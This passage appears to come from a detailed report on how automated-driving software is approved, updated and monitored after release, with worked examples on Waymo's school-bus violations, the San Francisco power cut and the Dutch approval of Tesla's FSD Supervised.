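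After retraining, an assessor should give credit for earlier mileage only where the maker has shown what changed and tested it. Refusing all credit would give makers a reason to delay safety repairs, because they would lose their whole record with every release.

### Updates under Regulation 185

Regulation 185 includes rules for software that changes after production. According to GlobalAutoRegs, makers may apply for a new approval that separates software for registered vehicles from software for new ones, for example when the rules or hardware change, and authorities should avoid duplicate tests where possible. Suppose a 2029 amendment requires a sensor that 2027 cars don't have. With separate approvals, the maker can send the older cars improved camera software without having to fit the sensor.

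France has proposed similar provisions for older regulations, including those on lane keeping and driver assistance. The proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026), would also clarify that production does not count as definitively discontinued while the maker is obtaining extensions for updates to registered vehicles. The UN working party discussed the proposal in September 2026 and asked for an amended version at its January 2027 session. The changes described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* would drop a requirement for lane-keeping and driver assistance systems to comply with the newer version of Regulation 156, which makes the RXSWIN mandatory.

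Britain wrote much of the draft text on updates for Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists Britain's proposal for an annex on software updates in September 2025 and its draft provisions on cybersecurity and updates in October. In November, Britain proposed deleting a paragraph on "software update validations". It presented this as a correction. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group should have removed the paragraph when it approved the October provisions. The deletion does not show that makers may skip validation, because Regulation 156 also requires them to confirm that each update has passed it.

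It is less clear when a change to an ADS is large enough to involve the authority. The list of topics for the next round of amendments, published by GlobalAutoRegs, includes "system updates and thresholds", which suggests the drafters consider the question unsettled. In December 2025, SAE also asked for clarification on what a manufacturer must provide in its safety case when the area of operation changes. Until there is an agreed threshold, two authorities could treat the same retrained model differently.

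### The United States: release first, recall if defective

In the United States, a maker can generally send new driving software to its cars without a federal regulator's approval. But if it determines that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days, notify the owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. This procedure is legally called a *recall*, though it need not involve a workshop visit. A wireless update can repair a software defect, and some fleets have received the update before the maker filed the recall report.

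NHTSA does not approve a recall's remedy beforehand, though it can investigate one that seems inadequate. Waymo's cars in Austin kept illegally passing stopped school buses after a software update in November 2025 and the recall that followed in December, which shows that a completed recall does not prove the defect is fixed. An update that changes how the cars drive but does not address a declared defect needs no recall report, so the public record covers only some changes. States can require more. California, for example, requires companies to get permission before extending their driverless service areas. NHTSA's list of possible chapters for its voluntary guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes "Post-Deployment Enhancement".

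Prior approval can prevent bad updates, but it also delays good ones. Suppose a known hazard injures one person a week, and an authority needs eight weeks to review the repair. Without the review, one repair in 20 would introduce a new fault that injures 20 people before the maker corrects it. On average, the review prevents one injury, but eight people are injured during the delay. Delaying an update that only makes the ride smoother causes no injuries, so the review is worthwhile. These numbers support a faster route for safety repairs. The maker can reduce injuries during the review by keeping its cars away from the hazard, if the cars can recognise it.

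### Changes agreed in advance

One faster route is for the maker and the authority to agree on certain changes at the time of approval. US law has allowed this for medical devices since December 2022, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the intended changes, their expected effects and how the maker will test them. If a change stays within the plan, the maker can release it without a new application.

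A plan for the shuttle might allow the maker to retrain the camera model on new recordings, provided the network design, sensors and operating domain stayed the same. An independent laboratory would test each version on pedestrians that the developers have never seen. The plan would limit the miss rate overall and for each group, such as wheelchair users, and would require a staged release with a fixed stopping rule. Any version that exceeded a limit would go to the authority.

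Under such a plan, the maker and the authority set the limits before they know the results, so the maker cannot lower the standard to fit a disappointing model. The authority also has more time for unusual changes. The Dutch proposal for an AI management system would avoid new approvals by relying on an audited organisation, whereas such a plan adds measurable limits for a particular product.

The main objection is that the plan fixes the tests in advance, but retraining can cause errors that nobody anticipated. A limit for wheelchair users, for example, helps only if someone thought to include it. The hidden test data also lose their value if the laboratory reports results too often or in too much detail. Mutual recognition is another difficulty, because a country that accepts the original approval would also accept future versions under a plan that its own experts did not help write.

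These objections matter less for changes to a detector with fixed labels, because a laboratory can count its outputs and a plan can therefore set meaningful limits. An end-to-end model has far fewer intermediate results to check, and a wider operating domain adds hazards that the original assessment did not cover. Authorities would have good reason to exclude both kinds of change from such plans at first.

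### Learning that continues in the vehicle

Regulation 156 defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, including changed configuration parameters. A car that kept training its own model would change without receiving a package. After a week, 1,000 cars could have 1,000 different models, none of which the maker had tested. Their checksums would no longer match those registered for their software identification number (RXSWIN), and one car's crash-free record would be little evidence that another car was safe.

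Limited adaptation is easier to approve. Suppose a car estimates its own braking ability and can adjust one parameter between 0.8 and 1.0. The maker can test the whole range, and the software can reject any value outside it. No comparable test is possible for a network with millions of parameters that may all change. The list of topics for the next round of UN amendments includes "software parameter adaptation", but not what the rules should allow.

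Makers can get most of the benefit of learning in the vehicle by collecting data from the cars, retraining centrally and distributing one tested version. The cars then learn more slowly, but the maker and the authority know which model they are running. An authority that wanted to allow learning in the vehicle would need some other safeguard, such as a fixed safety layer outside the model that limits the car's actions regardless of what the model has learned.

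## Monitoring vehicles in service

Test fleets drive too little for any maker to show before release how often its driving system will kill or seriously injure people. The UN and EU rules therefore leave part of the evidence to be collected after approval. The maker has to monitor its approved vehicles on the road and report safety-relevant events, and the authority can reconsider the approval. Op den Camp and de Gelder want this monitoring to show early when a system responds differently from the one that passed the assessment. A software release, an ageing sensor or a change in traffic can cause such a difference.

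The EU rule for fully automated vehicles distinguishes *in-service monitoring*, the evidence a maker gathers from its vehicles and other sources, from *in-service reporting*, the part of that evidence it passes on. The table follows an invented event through the process, in which the driverless shuttle from earlier sections drives into 20 cm of water in an underpass and no one is injured.

| Step | In the flooded underpass | How it can fail |
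|---|---|---|
| Record | The shuttle stores its position, the time and its software version | The software noticed nothing unusual and stored nothing |
| Detect | The maker's search of fleet data finds the event | Nobody wrote a search for water |
| Classify | The maker decides whether it must report an event without injuries | Staff file it as weather damage |
| Report | The authority receives a description | The report arrives after the next cloudburst |
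| Find the cause | The rain sensor read zero while water remained on the road | The team blames a faulty sensor and stops looking |
| Correct | Shuttles avoid underpasses after heavy rain until the cameras can recognise water | The repair covers only this underpass |
| Revise the safety case | The maker adds the hazard, a new limit and a way to check it | The software changes but the argument does not |
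| Restrict or withdraw | The authority acts if the repair fails | Another country granted the approval |

In a proposal published by UNECE in April 2026, the European Commission reworded the UN rules' explanation of how monitoring, reporting, analysis and updates connect. It removed the word "expected" to avoid implying an obligation.

### What the vehicle stores

Under the EU rule, an active driving system must record 17 types of event, including collisions, failures, emergency manoeuvres, minimal risk manoeuvres and messages to or from a remote operator. For each event, the vehicle stores the reason, date, time, position and software version. Investigators must be able to read the data after a crash, even without the main power supply. When the memory is full, the vehicle overwrites the oldest entries first.

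These entries show what the system did better than they show why. The clock may be off by one second, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m. The list does not require camera images, but the draft global regulation requires vehicles to keep them from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In Tempe, the system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, so a recording of that length would have covered the whole encounter. Sidley adds that makers must supply the information needed to interpret the stored data.

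Both recorders depend on a trigger, and a mistake that the system doesn't detect may not trigger them. For example, a car can illegally pass a stopped school bus, hit nothing, and cause none of the 17 occurrences on the EU list. Crossing into another lane is on the list, but the vehicle has to store it only if a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or a similar event follows within 30 seconds. To find such mistakes, the maker needs to run its own searches or get reports from people outside the car.

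### Which events the maker must report

Under the EU rule, a collision that happens while the system is driving is a *critical occurrence* if someone needs medical attention, an airbag deploys or the damage exceeds a threshold. The maker must notify the authorities of a critical occurrence without delay. It has one month to report other listed problems that it needs to remedy, and it must report on its vehicles' safety performance every year.

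Once in force, Regulation 185 will require reports of *critical* and *significant* occurrences (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). The regulation's guidance covers separate templates for short-term and periodic reports. Drafters were still working on examples of vehicles operating outside their domain, according to a UNECE status paper.

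One criterion in the UN text is *delta-V*, the change in a vehicle's speed during an impact. Existing event data recorders in cars use a similar trigger, a change of more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. This works for collisions between cars of similar weight, but less well for other collisions. If a 12-tonne bus hits a parked 1.2-tonne car at 50 km/h and the two move on together, the bus slows by only 4.5 km/h while the car speeds up to 45 km/h. If the same bus hits a pedestrian, its speed changes by about 0.3 km/h. Injury therefore has to be a separate criterion, and the maker has to learn of the injury, which is difficult when somebody walks away and sees a doctor the next day.

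### The US crash-reporting order

NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021 under its *Standing General Order*, which covers automated driving and Level 2 driver assistance. Under the version in force since June 2025, a company must report a crash within five days if it involves a death, hospital treatment, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag deployment. This applies only if the system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

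In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA announced in May that it was asking the White House budget office to approve the collection for another three years. The request also streamlined the requirements to reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information.

The reports help the agency find crashes worth investigating, but they are a poor basis for comparing companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that early reports can be incomplete or unverified, that several may describe the same crash, and that companies differ in how much they learn about their crashes. The order also does not supply the distance each fleet drove, which is needed to interpret crash counts. Because the order is based on crashes, it misses dangerous behaviour that happened not to cause one, including both of the Waymo cases below.

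### One claim, its indicator and its threshold

A *safety performance indicator* is a measured quantity with a threshold, used to check whether a claim in the safety case still holds. *Lagging* indicators count harm, such as crashes and injuries, while *leading* indicators count events that may precede harm, such as near misses or late detections.

Take the claim that the shuttle's camera model misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians at 50 m at night. The indicator could be the share of pedestrians confirmed by lidar at close range whom the camera model had not detected at 50 m. Suppose 50 shuttles pass 50,000 lidar-confirmed pedestrians a month at night. If the miss rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the maker should expect 50 misses a month and could set the threshold at 66. At that rate, the count would reach the threshold by chance in about one month in 60. If the miss rate doubled, the count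 would almost certainly reach it in the first month. If the miss rate rose by only 20%, the count would reach it in about one month in four, so the maker should also watch the yearly total, where 720 misses instead of 600 would stand out.

A lagging indicator would be useless for this claim. If each shuttle drives four hours a night and the fleet kills pedestrians at the rate the safety case allows, it would kill one at night about once in 1,400 years. Even a system ten times as dangerous would take 140 years on average to cause the first death.

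The leading indicator is also incomplete, because it leaves out anyone whom both the camera and the lidar miss. Fitting thermal cameras to a few shuttles would show how often that happens. An assessor should also check that the maker set the threshold before seeing the data, and what the maker has committed to do when the count crosses it. For the shuttle, a reasonable response would be to lower the speed at night while engineers investigate.

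### Crash precursors in the SHRP2 data

The main question about any leading indicator is whether it helps predict future crashes. *TRL's In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research organisation, favours combining leading and lagging indicators because leading ones produce far more data, but notes that nobody has yet established how leading indicators correlate with higher risk. Since this correlation cannot be known before deployment, TRL recommends collecting some of the data as soon as possible.

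GlobalAutoRegs summarises an analysis that the European Commission presented to the UN working group in October 2026. The Commission tested how well simple measures of distance and time separate crashes from normal driving. It used data from SHRP2, an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers, mostly between 2010 and 2013. The dataset contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. *Distance headway*, the gap to the vehicle ahead, had an *area under the curve* of 0.883, and time to collision had one of 0.832.

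The area under the curve is the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect measure would give 1. Headway therefore ranks about 88% of such pairs correctly, which is a good result for a measure that any car with a forward radar can record.

This is much weaker evidence that headway predicts crashes. Two vehicles about to collide are close together by definition, so a measure taken late enough will separate crashes from normal driving even if it gave no useful warning. The area under the curve also doesn't reflect how rare crashes are. If the scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal spread, a threshold that catches 80% of crashes would also flag 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, that threshold would raise about 25,000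 false alarms for every crash it catches.

Headway could still be an indicator for a whole fleet, because a maker can follow the rate of short gaps without reacting to each one. But the maker needs to know whether a higher rate this month means more crashes later. It can find out by counting short gaps for several releases or cities and comparing the counts with crashes in the following period. Another limitation is that SHRP2 recorded human drivers, who often crash because they are distracted or follow too closely, whereas an automated car may keep its distance well and still fail to recognise a pedestrian. The Commission plans to extend the work to other datasets and to field data.

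### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and judged that similar incidents had likely happened before, given how far the fleet had driven.

The Austin school district, which has cameras on its buses, counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles between the start of term in August and late November. At least five came after Waymo told the district it had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses picked up and dropped off children, but Waymo declined. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already received the update.

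The passes continued, and in January 2026, when the count in Austin had risen above 20, the NTSB opened its own investigation. Its preliminary report about a pass on 12 January describes a different kind of error. The car sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on, the worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. A better camera model alone would not have prevented this error. None of the passes in Austin injured a child.

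The situation was foreseeable, since the rule appears in every state's driving handbook and the school buses run on a timetable. A bystander's video and the school district's cameras revealed the problem. Reports under the crash-reporting order could not have revealed it because there was no crash. Five months after the first cases in Austin, the correction was still incomplete.

The maker and the regulator should not have relied on a short quiet period after the update. Nineteen passes in about 13 weeks is roughly three every two weeks, so two weeks without a pass after a repair would barely support the claim that the rate had fallen at all. By the zero-failure bound, showing a 90% reduction takes about 21 school weeks without a pass, more than half a school year. Waymo could have obtained evidence faster by staging encounters with buses on a closed site, varying the direction of approach,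 the light and the moment the signals start. Counting the encounters in which its cars stopped correctly would also have helped, because the number of violations alone does not give a failure rate.

Granting the district's request would have removed most of the risk during the investigation. Waymo would have lost a few hours of service a day, and the cars would have needed only a clock to comply, whereas a ban on construction zones would have required them to recognise the zones.

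### The power cut as a test of monitoring

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 was also foreseeable. A substation fire had blacked out much of the city centre in April 2017, and Waymo already had a rule for dark traffic signals, so it had considered how a single car should handle a single junction. But it had evidently not prepared its remote staff for requests for help from hundreds of cars within a few hours.

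Residents noticed the stopped cars immediately, and Waymo suspended its service that evening. It resumed the next day and announced a software change two days later. The full extent of the stoppages became public only in 2026, in a filing by the city's transport agency. Nobody will know from experience whether the change works at this scale until there is another large power cut.

Reporting rules designed for single vehicles work badly for this kind of event. The US order covers crashes, so it doesn't apply to a car waiting at a junction. Under the EU rule, each car would have recorded its request to the remote operator, but each record would have looked ordinary. The useful indicator is the number of cars waiting at the same time, which only the maker can see, through its control centre.

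The response also has to be quick. In the earlier example with invented staffing, 829 cars send about 166 requests for help a minute when the signals fail, and remote workers can answer 40 a minute. The queue grows by about 126 cars in the first minute, so there is no time to hold a meeting before acting. An automatic rule could stop sending out cars once 40 are waiting for help, direct those still moving to safe places and alert the emergency services.

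Faults in shared software need an equally fast response even when they appear in one car at a time. A fleet that drives 600,000 km a day will meet a situation that arises once per million kilometres about 18 times in 30 days. Its maker could therefore comply with the EU's one-month reporting period while its cars repeated the same mistake about 18 times. The maker should restrict the operation as soon as it has a plausible explanation for the fault, and lift the restriction if that explanation proves wrong.

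### Checking for missing and unclear reports

An authority that receives few reports cannot tell from them alone whether the fleet is safe or the maker overlooks events, but a second source can help. Suppose the maker reports 60 collisions in a city, the police and insurers know of 40, and 30 appear in both sets. The maker has reported 30 of those 40, or 75%. If it reported 75% of all collisions, the true total is about 80. The total is probably higher, because serious collisions are more likely to appear in both sets. The authority can use roadside cameras to check reports of near misses in the same way, as Austin's school district in effect did with its buses.

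Unclear definitions make the comparison harder. In October 2026 the United Kingdom listed problems in Regulation 185 and GTR 26, including a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence". GlobalAutoRegs also lists undefined units, missing rows in the reporting templates, and two templates that divide vehicle damage into different areas. Two manufacturers could report the same collision differently and both have a defensible reading of the rules. These defects are easy to fix, but manufacturers will start building their reporting systems before the amendments arrive.

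Confidentiality is a harder problem, because makers have reasons to protect their designs and passengers' data. Strict confidentiality would leave each maker to discover hazards such as flooded underpasses for itself, while full publication might discourage staff from recording doubtful events. One compromise is to publish the scenario and the type of failure without naming the maker or giving details of the software. The UN's planned guidance on developing test scenarios from monitoring could serve this purpose. But a city that wants to know whether one company's cars block its fire engines also needs the company's name, the places and the times. The British list of issues also includes the limited scope of the confidentiality provisions.

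### The Commission's proposed amendments

The European Commission's October 2026 proposals for the next round of UN amendments would address several of these weaknesses. They include measurable criteria for the classes of occurrence, delta-V thresholds for every category of vehicle, longer reporting templates, leading safety performance indicators and rules for sharing confidential data. They would also divide responsibilities between the maker and the operator of the vehicles. Waymo was both during the power cut, but where the two are separate, the operator may know before the maker does that cars are waiting for help.

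The proposed emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures would require preparation for events like those in San Francisco and Wuhan. A useful plan would state who can suspend the service, how stopped cars leave live lanes if the data link is down, how the fire service can move a stopped car, and what conditions must be met before the cars return to service. An authority can check the plan with an unannounced exercise at a busy hour, ideally in a simulator connected to the real control centre.

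Another proposal would explicitly link findings to corrective action and to a review of the approval. Under EU law, authorities can already order corrections and recalls or stop further sales if vehicles pose a serious risk, and the 1958 Agreement provides for withdrawing an approval. But there is no agreed point at which repeated events lead to a review. A rule could require one whenever the same hazard recurs after the maker has declared it repaired. In Austin, such a rule would have required a review in November 2025, before the recall and about two months before the NTSB began its investigation.

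## A worked case: Tesla's supervised driving system in Europe

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised, a driving system built around one large neural network. RDW approved it although the UN rule for such systems did not allow everything it does. Tesla has since renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

Under either name, the system is SAE Level 2 driver assistance. It steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at junctions, on motorways and in towns. The driver may let go of the wheel but has to watch the road and be ready to take over at once. According to RDW, sensors monitor the driver's eyes and check whether the driver's hands are available. The system warns inattentive drivers, and those who remain inattentive temporarily cannot switch it on.

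The crash record of such a system measures driver and system together. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 km, and drivers fail to correct one mistake in 1,000. That gives one crash per million km. An update then halves the rate of mistakes, but drivers trust the system more and now fail to correct one in 250. Crashes double to one per 500,000 km, an increase that tests of the software alone would not reveal.

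### What UN Regulation 171 did not allow

UN Regulation 171 sets the requirements for driver control assistance systems. Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's online collection of evidence, lists five exemptions that it requested. They would let the system:

- start manoeuvres by itself on motorways without asking the driver to hold the wheel, provided it can monitor the driver visually
- do the same on all other roads
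- start a manoeuvre even if it has just warned the driver to pay attention
- corner with more sideways acceleration than the regulation permits
- in certain cases exceed the detected speed limit to match the surrounding traffic

Two RDW officials, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), explain in their presentation *ADAS L2 developments* why an end-to-end model may not fit the regulation. Developers sometimes have no practical way to hold it to specific limits, and its behaviour may not be repeatable enough for traditional tests. These reasons support some exemptions better than others. They are weak grounds for exempting a car from a limit on its speed, because a simple program outside the network can enforce one. They are also weak grounds for letting a car change lanes while its driver is looking away, because that decision depends on how much inattention to tolerate, whatever the software.

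### How an Article 39 exemption works

Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, the EU's main law on vehicle approval, lets authorities approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The procedure has four steps:

1. The maker explains the conflict, describes how it ensures at least the level of safety that the waived requirements provide, and presents test results that prove it.
2. If a national authority accepts the proof, it grants a provisional approval that is valid only in its own country. Other member states may recognise it.
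3. The authority asks the European Commission to authorise the approval for the whole EU, and the member states vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. A majority requires 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population.
4. If the Commission authorises the approval, Article 40 obliges it to start adapting the rule itself. If it refuses, the national authority has to revoke the provisional approval after six months.

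FSD Supervised has to be compared with a system that meets the waived requirements. For hands-off driving in towns, that would be a similar system that makes drivers keep their hands on the wheel. RDW instead compared FSD Supervised with recent Teslas that did not have it. That baseline is easier to obtain, but the comparison addresses a somewhat different question.

### What RDW did

RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June 2026, its testing took more than 3,000 hours and more than 1,000 test runs. RDW tested the system on tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million km driven with the system in Europe, checked how Tesla had collected its data, and had its own experts review the statistics.

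Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe a procedure much like the one for automated driving systems, from the audit of the manufacturer's safety management to the track tests. The car takes a "driving behaviour exam" on public roads, and RDW reviews the safety concept a second time before deciding whether to approve the system.

RDW granted the approval on 10 April 2026 for software version 2026.3.6, according to The Next Web (2026). Tesla must report on the system's performance every month, instead of once a year as the rules normally require.

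On 3 November, RDW announced that it had approved changes at Tesla's request. Drivers could previously let the system exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. The most important change lowers that maximum to 10%, as Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the margin returns to zero whenever the car starts and that other speed-related functions are off by default.

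On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, the change lowers the highest speed from 75 to 55 km/h. With a half-second delay before braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 55 km/h stops in 24 m. After the same distance, a car that started at 75 km/h would still be travelling at 56 km/h.

### What 24 million kilometres show about deaths

In June, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". If nobody died, the zero-failure bound from the section on failure rates gives a death rate of at most one per 8 million km, with 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock used the American rate for 2013, which was one death per 148 million km. The Dutch record is therefore compatible with a death rate 18 times as high as the American one.

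At the American death rate, 24 million km of driving would produce 0.16 deaths on average, so ordinary drivers would have an 85% chance of covering that distance without a death. A system ten times as deadly would still have a 20% chance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a system matches the American rate would take 275 million miles without a death, which the fleet would need more than three years to drive at its pace in those first two months. Dutch roads are safer than American ones, so showing that the system matches Dutch drivers would take even longer.

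The incident count is also hard to interpret, because RDW's explanation does not define "relevant incident". Alvarez (2026), in *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process*, mentions that Tesla reported three collisions in 7 million km of Dutch driving away from motorways. If RDW's figures cover the same driving, RDW does not treat every collision as relevant.

Three collisions would be an encouraging result if Tesla counted minor collisions, but unremarkable if it counted only major ones. At the rates Tesla publishes for its manually driven cars in Europe with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, the same distance would produce about seven collisions, of which about two would be major.

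In late November, RDW said it had not needed to intervene over any relevant incident since April, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). This is weaker than the June statement, because it does not rule out incidents that RDW thought needed no action.

### Tesla's evidence

Tesla argues that the system is at least as safe as manual driving, and often safer. Its largest dataset covers almost 2 billion miles that customers in North America drove with the system in 2025. The table shows major collisions per million miles. The figures for manual driving are for Teslas with active safety features.

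| Road type | FSD Supervised, North America | Manual, North America | Manual, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Main roads | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
| Busier local roads | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
| Minor local roads | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

The rates are 40% to 69% lower than for manual driving in North America. Compared with manual driving in Europe, they are 43% lower on main roads and 16% lower on busier local roads, with no statistically significant difference on the other two road types. The European comparison may understate the system's benefit because it compares the system's driving on more dangerous American roads with manual driving on safer European ones.

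Tesla acknowledges that these comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may switch the system on when driving is easy and take over before a difficult junction. The difference would then partly reflect when people use the system.

RDW also warned in April that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. Neither critics nor Tesla can therefore assume that the European version shares the American version's crash rates or the faults under investigation in the United States.

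There is much less evidence from Europe. Tesla's test drivers covered 994,000 miles (1.6 million km) without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system. At the European rates for manual driving in the table, ordinary drivers would be expected to have about 0.25 major collisions over the same distance and mix of roads, which gives them a 78% chance of having none. Even the 1.8 million km that RDW used is far too little to compare rates of serious crashes. RDW's conclusion about safety must therefore rest mainly on tests, on more frequent events such as emergency braking, and on judgement.

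Tesla reports 77% to 97% fewer automatic emergency braking events in Europe with the system than in manual driving. This suggests the system leaves more room for error. But like counts of hard braking, this figure may leave out close calls with pedestrians whom the cameras overlook.

### How much the driver contributes

Tesla also tested the system on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. It chose routes with many difficult places and had not trained the system on those routes. Over 611 runs, the cars passed about 233,000 junctions, crossings, signs and similar features. The cars handled 99% of these without the safety driver intervening, and Tesla recorded no safety-critical events.

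The remaining 1% amounts to 2,267 failures in about 23,000 km, or one every 10 km. There may have been fewer interventions than this, because Tesla may have counted a single intervention at a junction with traffic lights twice. The failure rate was highest at bus lanes and stop signs, at about 7%, and drivers intervened at one traffic light in 40. The routes were harder than normal driving. The tests are good evidence that the system can cope with unfamiliar streets, but they also show that its safety there depended on a driver watching it.

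The main uncertainty is therefore whether customers supervise as well as trained testers do. Tesla examined 513 million lane changes in North America and found that the system had warned the driver about inattention within the seven seconds before 2.5% of them, or almost 13 million. The figure leaves out distracted drivers whom the monitoring did not detect, and it comes from the North American version of the monitoring. In Europe, more than 90% of test drivers checked a mirror, window or screen before the car crossed the lane line. These were Tesla's own drivers, so the result is weak evidence of how attentive a customer would be after using the system every day for six months.

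The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) concentrates on this weakness. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* argues that people supervise less well the more capable a system appears, and that monitoring can reduce this effect but not remove it. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asks RDW how hands-off driving affects reaction times, whether the monitoring detects a phone in the driver's hand, and how RDW assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use. RDW's June explanation answers none of these questions in any detail.

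An assessor could get better evidence by following a sample of new customers for several months, measuring how quickly they respond to unexpected situations at the start and end of that period, and comparing them with drivers of a system that requires hands on the wheel. This would also provide the comparison that Article 39 calls for.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

RDW says it cannot always disclose details, because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information. It has described its procedure but has not published the results of the comparison behind its decision. In April it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, and in June "at least as safe". The weaker claim may be enough for Article 39, but outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence changed or only the wording.

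The confidentiality also made a dispute in June hard to settle. Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW and Swedish regulators its own published safety statistics. *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ten of the 11 traffic safety researchers Reuters consulted criticised the figures. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval. *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports him saying that Tesla's claim was open to doubt but had played no part in RDW's assessment. RDW denied that Tesla had misled it.

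The researchers and RDW could both be right, since an authority can set aside a company's advertising and rely on better data. To show that it did so, RDW could publish the rates it compared, the distances behind them, its definition of a relevant incident and the number of reported collisions of each type. It could add the new figures each month, since it already receives them.

### Updates after approval

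RDW concluded that the November changes would not have adverse or unexpected effects. According to 凤凰网, it did not amend the approval document because the original approval still applied under the same conditions. Leaving the document unchanged is reasonable for the speed margin, since the new range lies within the old one. But the case shows that a change can matter a great deal for safety without requiring a new approval.

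A new driving model is a harder case. The day before the Dutch approval was announced, Elon Musk said the forthcoming version 15 has ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, according to The Next Web. If Tesla brings such a model to Europe, most of the evidence from the tests and the 24 million km will be about different software. Gouweleeuw and Mostert say that an assessment has to cover how each update affects the exemptions. The assessment should also cover drivers, because they may pay less attention when a model makes fewer mistakes.

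### One authority decides first

By early November, the Netherlands and nine other EU countries had approved the system. The other nine did so by recognising the Dutch decision, and RDW informed them of the November changes after it had approved the changes itself. In practice, RDW therefore decides on updates for all ten countries.

Recognition does not have to be automatic. Finland's authority, Traficom (2026), discussed the system with RDW and Tesla, and in June it was still unable to decide. Reuters also reported on emails in which regulators in the Nordic countries and the Netherlands itself expressed doubts. *Tesla's FSD Must Win 55% States, 65% Population Vote After Safety Concerns* summarises these as concerns about speeding, icy roads and ways for drivers to get round the restrictions on phone use. A second opinion is useful on ice, for example, because Tesla's European test distance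 includes only about 64,000 km in Finland, and not all of that can have been on winter roads.

The vote gives other countries more influence than recognition does. Germany said it would support EU-wide approval if Tesla renamed the system and limited the speed margin to 10%, and the November changes met both conditions. But for almost seven months before that, Dutch drivers could use a margin that other governments considered too high. A review by several authorities before the first approval might have found the problem earlier, though it would have delayed the system.

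ETSC objects that the committee meets in private and gives outside experts no formal way to take part. Because of Article 40, a vote on one company's product would also commit the Commission to changing the rules for all makers. ETSC wants a public discussion first, and points out that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate crashes involving such systems. In response to the general concern, RDW says that hands-off driving is not new, since BMW and Ford already have approvals for it on motorways. Those approvals do not cover cities, where Tesla's system has to deal with pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights.

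The committee discussed the system in May but did not vote then or in October. The Commission has moved the next meeting twice, and the committee could now vote on 15 December 2026. *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) counts 12 supporting countries after Italy's endorsement in November, three fewer than the minimum. According to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026), the Commission has said that Tesla still has to make safety-related changes before it can receive EU-wide approval. If the vote is postponed, the national approvals would stay in force and the system would remain available in only some EU countries.
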